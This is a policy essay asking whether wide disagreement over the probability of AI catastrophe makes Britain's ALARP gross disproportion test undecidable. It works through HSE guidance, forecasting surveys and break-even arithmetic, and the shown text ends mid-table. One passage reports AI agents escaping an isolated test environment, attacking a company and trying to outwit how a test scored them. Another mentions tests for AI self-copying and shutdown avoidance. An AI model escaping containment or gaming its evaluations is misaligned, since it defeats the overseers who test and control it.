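# Does disagreement over the probability of AI catastrophe make gross disproportion tests undecidable?

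## What the gross disproportion test asks

The gross disproportion test is a rule of British health and safety law about how much an organisation must do to reduce a risk it creates. The organisation may refuse a safety measure only if the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. It may not refuse a measure just because the cost is somewhat larger than the benefit. Inspectors use the test at sites such as chemical works and nuclear power stations. Several authors have proposed it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which some researchers think could cause deaths on a very large scale.

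Applying the test to a rare disaster requires some view of how likely the disaster is. A safeguard against an explosion is worth more if the explosion is likely than if it is remote, so its cost may be disproportionate in one case and not in the other. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, which raises the question of whether the test can still give a definite answer.

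### The duty and the computation

The test sets the limit of a broader duty to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The organisation under this duty, called the duty holder, must reduce the risk and justify any measure it refuses. Statutes usually say "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator for safety at work, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes the idea as central to the British health and safety system, including the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

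Risks in the "intolerable" region are so high that no comparison of costs and benefits can justify taking them, while risks in the "broadly acceptable" region are so low that HSE does not usually press for further reductions. The gross disproportion test matters mainly for risks between these two regions.

The wording of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, died when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner's only defence was that this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that the wall had looked sound, and that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, at an unreasonable cost. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument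 because only some roadways needed support, and the Board had never weighed the cost of supporting those against the danger.

Lord Justice Asquith said the Board should have made "a computation", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". He added that the owner must make this computation before the accident, so the risk is always an estimate. Lord Justice Tucker said in the same case that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE bases its guidance to inspectors on these two judgments, and concludes from them that a duty holder's ability to afford a measure is irrelevant.

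### From a computation to a ratio

In HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* the computation becomes a division. Write *C* for the cost of a measure, *B* for the money value of the harm it can be expected to prevent, and *D* for the disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which a duty holder may refuse. The rule is then:

*refuse only if C / B > D*

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only when its benefits exceed its costs, which amounts to setting *D* at 1. Under ALARP, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, and so may have to spend several pounds to prevent one pound's worth of harm.

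The ratio of costs to benefits that counts as gross disproportion is a matter of custom. HSE traces its rules of thumb to its own submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs could be up to 3 times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear directorate started from those figures, and its directorate for hazardous installations used similar ones. But HSE also states that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is "gross", that inspectors must judge case by case, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what factors to consider.

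HSE wants the factor to rise with the risk, in line with Tucker's remark, so the probability enters the test twice. It determines the benefit of a measure, and it helps to determine the factor that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed. If one assessor puts the chance of a public disaster a hundred times higher than a colleague does, she computes a benefit a hundred times larger for the same measure. If she also classes the risk as high and he classes it as low, she applies a factor of 10 where he applies 2, and the most she would make the duty holder spend is five hundred times his figure.

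HSE's second reason for using larger factors at higher risks is that a bias towards safety partly compensates for imprecise estimates. But HSE concedes in a footnote that the greatest uncertainties generally concern less likely events with worse consequences, so the factor is not largest where the estimates are least certain.

The ratio is also only one part of an ALARP case. For most hazards, HSE first looks at whether the duty holder follows established good practice. It usually expects anyone who uses a calculation to reject a measure to include a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the conclusion holds when the inputs change. HSE considers formal cost-benefit analysis most useful in high-hazard industries and for new technologies with potentially serious consequences, a description that fits frontier AI reasonably well.

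### The chemical plant

In an example in the checklist, HSE works out how much a company should spend on a measure that eliminates the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put its rate at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run.

| Harm | People | Value per case (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
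| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

At these values, all the casualties of one explosion come to about £37.1 million. A rate of 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years is a chance of roughly 1 in 4,000, and multiplying that by the £37.1 million gives the £9,283. The method is coarse and ignores discounting and inflation. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so it concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The company has to justify any smaller factor.

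Every row of the table includes the explosion rate, so the benefit and the ceiling are both proportional to it. For the same plant, casualties and safeguard, a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a benefit of about £93,000 and a ceiling of about £930,000. A rate of 1 in a million reduces them to about £930 and £9,300.

In its introduction for new staff, HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE gives no probability for the explosion. By the same arithmetic as before, using the chemical plant's explosion rate and lifetime and counting only deaths, preventing it is worth about £50,000. The £1 million is then about 20 times the benefit, so a company could refuse to spend it even at a factor of 10. The verdict is obvious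 only to someone who already assumes that the explosion is more likely than about 1 in 50,000 a year, which may well be a sensible assumption for sites where 150 people could die.

### Proposals to use the test for AI

An early proposal concerned the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, hiring or law enforcement, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, objected that this left no room to consider cost, although a provider could always take one more measure. The Commission had already insisted on a literal reading of the same phrase for medical devices. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic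 reasoning in a separate document.

They saw ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's alternative, "as far as technically feasible". ALARP takes cost into account but weights the balance heavily towards safety. They also thought it suited AI well because AI has a "fat tail" of improbable but very grave outcomes, and ALARP permits a larger disproportion as the risk grows.

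That last argument has a difficulty. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves observe that courts rarely do the similar balancing in negligence law with algebraic precision, because precise probabilities are so hard to assign. They are even harder to assign when the risk is fat-tailed. In any case, the EU did not adopt the proposal, and the final text of the Act, adopted in 2024, kept the language of technical feasibility.

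Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the test to frontier AI. They discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases in the 1960s, and AI developers have recently begun to use them. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that this is difficult for AI, because if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer might still deploy the model once further risk reduction had become grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

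The suggestion is brief, gives no disproportion factor or worked figures, and does not remove the difficulty as it stands. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any measure that makes it less likely, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. A developer can use the test to justify declining a measure only after someone has assigned the catastrophe a finite value as well as a probability.

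*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the ALARP principle to neural networks and other opaque models in safety-critical engineering, where the hazards are those of the plant or structure concerned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among the established ways of deciding which risks to accept, and contrasts it with what frontier developers mostly do. These developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a model triggers particular safeguards, and many increasingly speak of marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline.

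### Whether any law already requires it

As of late 2026, no law specific to frontier AI appears to bind developers to ALARP. In Britain, where one would most expect such a law, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The first gap the committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Its suggestions include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Parliament could write such a duty in ALARP terms, as it did with the general duties of the 1974 Act, or make it stricter.

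HSE reads those general duties as covering risks to the public as well as to employees, so a lawyer might try to extend them to the harm a British laboratory's model does after release. Whether that would succeed is an open legal question, but the proposals to apply ALARP to AI do not depend on it.

In October 2026, the British government instead tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has asked developers to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, on new standards.

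Elsewhere the obligations are mostly about process. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), California and the EU require frontier developers to report incidents, evaluate models, manage risk and protect whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, and the bills before the US Congress have not yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*. None of these summaries mentions a rule that a developer must keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The dispute over probability therefore concerns a proposed use of the test, and no developer has yet won or lost a case on it.

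### What "undecidable" means here

The gross disproportion test is undecidable for a given measure, in the sense used here, when competent assessors using defensible inputs reach opposite verdicts on that measure. This differs from the meaning in logic and computer science, where an undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can solve in every case.

Suppose a safeguard at HSE's chemical plant costs £50,000 and eliminates the explosion risk, and that both assessors accept a factor of 10. One assessor takes the explosion rate to be 1 in 100,000 a year, so the cost is 5.4 times the benefit and she requires the safeguard. The other takes the rate to be 1 in a million a year, which makes the ratio 54, and lets the company refuse. If neither rate can be shown from the evidence to be unreasonable, the test has no definite answer for this safeguard. If the safeguard cost £5,000, both assessors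 would require it, and if it cost £500,000, both would let the company refuse, even though they would still disagree just as much about the explosion rate.

The word "defensible" is important. An assessor who picks a rate without evidence makes a mistake that a regulator can correct, so her choice does not make the test undecidable. At a chemical plant, the regulator can usually correct it using failure records and engineering models. For AI catastrophe, whether a regulator can correct such a mistake depends on where the published probabilities come from.

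## How far published estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and why

Nearly every published probability of AI catastrophe is a judgement that somebody gave to a survey, a forecasting tournament or a journalist. Engineers can estimate how often chemical plants explode partly by counting past explosions, but there are no AI catastrophes to count. In 2023, 22 people discussed the question for two months, and their final answers still ranged from one in a million to 55%. Part of the spread in the wider literature comes from people answering different questions, but groups with opposing views have also differed by a factor of more than a hundred on the same question.

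### Recent estimates

The most carefully specified recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. In the "slow" scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 for the slow scenario, and 1% and 10% for the rapid one.

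AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks chatbots the same question. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the researchers' median answer as 10% and their mean as 18.3%. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

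Some researchers at AI companies have published higher figures under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in an interview described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the interviews, concedes that its sample is unrepresentative because it found people through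 its own contacts and safety-team members are over-represented. The lowest figures come from forecasters whose names the organisers withheld.

Those forecasters took part in one of two older exercises by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together people who disagreed and recorded whether they changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up, which ran in 2023.

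Two entries in the table also show how much the event and the conditions can vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds, and its threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate, which is conditional on somebody building powerful AI.

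| Who and when | Event | Horizon and condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, median expert, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, slow / rapid progress | 0.08% / 1% |
| Same | Same | By 2050, slow / rapid progress | 1% / 5% |
| Same | Same | By 2100, slow / rapid progress | 2% / 10% |
| Same | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |
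| AI researchers, survey of December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030, business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
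| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | No date reported | At least 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | No date reported | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Tournament medians, 2022: superforecasters / experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% / 3% |
| Same | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% / 12% |
| Follow-up medians, 2023: sceptics / concerned | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% / 20% |

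### What happened when the two sides argued

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 forecasters: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. They worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to share their most persuasive arguments. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

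The makeup of the two groups may explain some of this. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. Critics also suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for AI risk, and that some of the experts knew little about those arguments.

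The follow-up tested that suspicion with fewer people and much more contact. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

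For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held fortnightly video calls in pairs. In each call they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for a "crux", a question whose answer would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, each group could describe the other's position well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap well.

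The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. This fall overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

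The search for cruxes produced about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That is an average over both possible answers, and a startling positive result could narrow the gap further. A regulator should probably not count on a few more years of evidence to settle the probability.

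The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Smartmania, about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. The panel survey had closed in June and the AI Impacts survey eighteen months before that, so neither reflects the attack. How close the attack comes to the METR crux is also debatable, since the agents were apparently trying to beat a test.

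### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides were closer on some other questions than in their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that over the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad.

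The concerned and sceptical groups disagree much more about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group. Someone who expects the transition in four centuries will give a low probability of catastrophe before 2100, even if she thinks the transition itself is dangerous.

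The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain hard even for a very capable AI. The sceptics have a respectable argument on the last point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so something else would have to kill the survivors.

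That argument explains only part of the gap. When both groups were asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's median was 32%. The survival of scattered groups would hardly matter to a safety regulator anyway, because a disaster that spared a third of humanity would still be far larger than any HSE has dealt with.

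These disputes stem from habits of judgement that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Neither starting point is plainly unreasonable, and a regulator probably could not prove either one wrong at a hearing.

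### Different questions, different numbers

The gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table exaggerates the disagreement, because the panel's medians vary with the date and the pace of progress. Even on the single question of whether AI will kill more than 10% of people, they range from 0.08% to 10%, a factor of 125.

Published estimates of AI "catastrophe" differ partly because they may refer to different events. In the tournament, superforecasters thought AI was between five and six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, and experts thought it was four times as likely. The median panel expert thinks an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050.

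Time horizons matter even more. In the slow world, the panel's median rises 25-fold between the 2030 question and the 2100 question. But the 2030 figure is about 0.02% a year and the 2100 figure about 0.03% if each is spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of the stated year. In the rapid world, the two are about 0.2% and 0.14% a year. An even spread is unrealistic, since most forecasters expect some decades to be more dangerous than others, but it removes nearly all of the apparent difference between the horizons. HSE's chemical-plant calculation uses an annual rate, so an assessor who mistakenly enters a probability "by 2100" inflates the risk about 75 times.

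The panel's figures are also conditional on the pace of AI progress. The panel's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and its estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. To obtain a single probability, a duty holder has to decide how likely each pace is, which is easy to get wrong. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report on the panel. It had asked members to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, and had presented the answers as the probabilities of each pace. Christiano's 20% is conditional on powerful AI arriving, so anyone who doubts that it will arrive this century could accept his reasoning and still report a much lower figure.

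Estimates for the same event can also change with the wording of the question. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the general public, a change of phrasing moved the median estimate of existential risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. AI researchers' answers also vary with wording, though less. In the AI Impacts survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2098, as Portfolio reports. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by how people respond to the questions.

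Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to AI Impacts' framing of its extinction question in an earlier round. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar results in 2023, with medians of 5% on most and 10% on one, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. This addresses wording and dropout reasonably well, but it does less to address the worry that people who care about AI risk are more likely to start the survey. In the 2024 round, about 90% of invited researchers did not respond. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers at frontier companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list, and so are probably under-represented.

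### The gap that remains

The fairest comparison holds the event, the date and the conditions fixed and changes only the people.

| Question | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 (tournament medians) | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI causes extinction, by 2100 (tournament medians) | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI kills over 60% of people, before 2100 (follow-up medians) | 1% | 32% | 32 |
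| AI causes existential catastrophe, by 2100 (follow-up medians, after discussion) | 0.12% | 20% | 170 |
| Same question, individual extremes after discussion | 0.0001% | 55% | 550,000 |

The estimates of the tournament's two groups differ by slightly less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). In the follow-up, the medians differ by slightly more than two orders of magnitude, and the most extreme individual estimates differ by nearly six.

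The gap of two orders of magnitude in the follow-up is partly a result of its design. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited only people whose estimates were below 1% or above 10%, so the two groups were far apart from the start. Even after two months they did not quite overlap, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. The 170-fold gap therefore describes two informed camps, while the eightfold gap in the tournament comes from broader groups.

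The individual extremes deserve less weight than the group medians. One sceptic's forecast of one in a million for the rest of the century implies great confidence about a technology that most of the other sceptics expected to exceed human cognitive abilities in that time. The lowest initial forecast, one in a billion, may have been a typing error, since one sceptic revised a forecast only to correct such an error. A regulator could reasonably ask for strong evidence before accepting either number, but would find it much harder to dismiss 0.12% or 20%, the median forecasts of two groups that had heard each other's case at length.

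Individual experts are often about as unsure of their own estimates as experts are divided from one another. In the panel's first rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all questions, and disagreement between experts for the other half. One member of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group that published estimates of AI and other risks, reported going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%. Someone whose estimate moves that much could reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard on different days.

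### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Their subtitle describes the practice as laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification". They accept that evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but point out that governments must choose which speculative dangers to address and give little attention to some, such as alien invasion. In their view, a probability should influence policy only if there is some reason to trust it, and they examine three possible reasons.

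An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but AI catastrophe has no such reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to take a rate. People have tried to build one from analogies, and *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects candidates such as the effects of human intelligence, of corporations and of existing AI systems. The starting probability of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 can be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines these candidates. That range spans more than three orders of magnitude and is wider than the gap between the two camps. Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise is worthwhile as a less speculative starting point, but a regulator cannot use it to choose between a sceptic's estimate and a pessimist's.

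Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits and physical laws, without waiting for many impacts. Nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI systems, the companies building them and the governments watching them will behave together, so nobody can derive a probability of AI catastrophe in this way.

That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has demonstrated skill at judging this kind of event. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve soon and often. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on such judgement concerns geopolitical events up to two years away. Waiting will not produce a proper score for the long-range forecasts either. If a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score them. The sceptics' median gave a probability of 99.88% to reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned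 median gave it 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only about 5 to 4.

News coverage tends to agree that the figures lack a scientific basis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the many people who answer "10%" may agree less than they appear to. The 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also gave a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The paper attributes this agreement partly to training data, which includes published polls of experts. People who work in AI read the same polls, and some of them may also be repeating the results.

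### Replies, and the record so far

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament before moving to the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress, and that people can use probabilities alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Her argument is strongest for near-term questions. Forecasters could earn trust by predicting the pace of AI correctly, but she does not settle how much of that trust should carry over to their forecasts of extinction.

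In her colleagues' tournament, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by twice as much. This one result is some reason to distrust the assumption that AI will develop gradually. But the sceptics in the follow-up already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so faster progress alone would not bring them to 20%. They would also have to change their minds about what such systems would do. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments while disagreeing about extinction.

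The institute is now collecting a better record. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the panel revisited a question from 2025 and forecast results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. These questions will resolve within a few years, but they concern capabilities and provide little direct evidence about deaths. Narayanan co-authored the paper that introduced the panel, so he evidently does not object to forecasting AI in general.

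Others defend the numbers because any decision about a risk involves a guess at its size, written down or not. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that sound engineering requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and revising it as understanding improves. They complain that AI developers' safety frameworks contain no such figures, and say that a company which thinks the risk acceptably low should publish its estimate for others to criticise. This demand fits the gross disproportion test, which requires the duty holder to make a computation before the accident. But publishing a figure does not make it accurate, and the company would have an obvious motive to guess low.

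Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of risk from frontier AI "highly unreliable" and warn that strict numerical limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They would let estimates inform decisions but not determine them, and would have companies rely mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to measure. A regulator could follow this advice for AI in general, but it fits poorly with a gross disproportion test, whose result may depend on the estimate.

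Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their work, accepts much of the criticism but notes that if nobody can trust a high estimate, nobody can trust a low one enough to declare restrictions on AI unnecessary. Under the gross disproportion test, a company that refuses a safeguard because catastrophe is too unlikely relies on an estimate just as much as the regulator who wants to impose it. On present evidence, neither could show that the other's estimate was unreasonable, at least if both put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 between about 0.1% and 20%.

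## When a disputed probability changes the verdict

Two assessors who put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and 20% would reach opposite verdicts only on safeguards with costs in a middle range, as in HSE's chemical plant example. A short calculation gives the limits of that range.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe has an annual probability *p* and would do harm worth *L*, and that a safeguard costing *C* a year removes a share *r* of that probability. The risk reduction is then *p × r*, and the expected benefit is *p × r × L* a year. With a disproportion factor of *D*, the duty holder must adopt the safeguard if

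*C ≤ D × p × r × L*

and may refuse it otherwise. This is HSE's ratio of cost to benefit with the benefit written out. The cost and the probability have to cover the same period, and many safeguards cost most in their first year. HSE handles this by adding up the discounted costs over the whole appraisal period and dividing by its length, and *C* is an annual average of this kind.

Dividing both sides by *D × r × L* leaves the probability on its own:

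*break-even probability = C / (D × r × L)*

An assessor requires the safeguard if their estimate is at or above the break-even probability and lets the duty holder refuse it if the estimate is below, no matter how large the gap. If the break-even probability is 1 in 1,200 a year, assessors who estimate 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 differ by a factor of ten, but both require the safeguard. Assessors who estimate 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,500 differ by a factor of 1.5, but only the first requires it.

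Suppose the defensible estimates run from a low value to a high one. If the break-even probability is below the lowest estimate, the test requires the safeguard on every estimate, and if it is above the highest, the test requires it on none. The verdict is contested only when the break-even probability lies between the two, which happens when the safeguard costs between *D × r × L* times the lowest estimate and *D × r × L* times the highest.

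So a regulator only needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below a threshold, which differs from safeguard to safeguard. This is often easier to determine than the probability itself.

### A catastrophe that kills 10,000 people

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. At £2 million per death, *L* is £20 billion. If a safeguard removes 30% of the probability, *r × L* is £6 billion. Both figures are disputable, but the example holds them fixed so that only the probability varies. Suppose also that defensible estimates of the annual probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

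Those limits roughly match the range in the published dispute. The sceptics' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up was 0.12% by 2100, or about 1 in 65,000 a year if spread evenly. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is more than 1 in 100 a year. Both estimates are for extinction or something close to it, which is surely less likely than a disaster that kills 10,000 people, so the example takes only the spread between the estimates and applies it to the smaller disaster.

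The safeguard's expected benefit is £60,000 a year on the lowest estimate and £60 million a year on the highest. At a disproportion factor of 10, the contested range therefore runs from £600,000 to £600 million a year. Three safeguards with the same effect and different costs fare very differently:

| Annual cost | Break-even probability at *D* = 1 | Break-even probability at *D* = 10 | Verdict |
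|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | Every assessor requires it, even at *D* = 1 |
| £50 million | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,200 | Contested at every *D* from 1 to 10 |
| £1 billion | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 | Every assessor lets the duty holder refuse, even at *D* = 10 |

The assessors with the lowest and highest estimates could each reasonably think the verdict on the £50 million safeguard obvious. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, its cost is more than 800 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate on any reading. At 1 in 100, its benefit exceeds its cost, so it would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test with no bias towards safety.

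Whether the safeguard is contested also depends on whose estimates count as defensible. The next table uses the same safeguard and a factor of 10, but replaces the hypothetical range with estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's two exercises, again spread evenly over the years to 2100.

| Estimates that count as defensible | Annual probability | Contested range of costs |
|---|---|---|
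| Hypothetical range | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | £600,000 to £600 million |
| Tournament medians, superforecasters and experts | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 2,600 | £2.9 million to £23 million |
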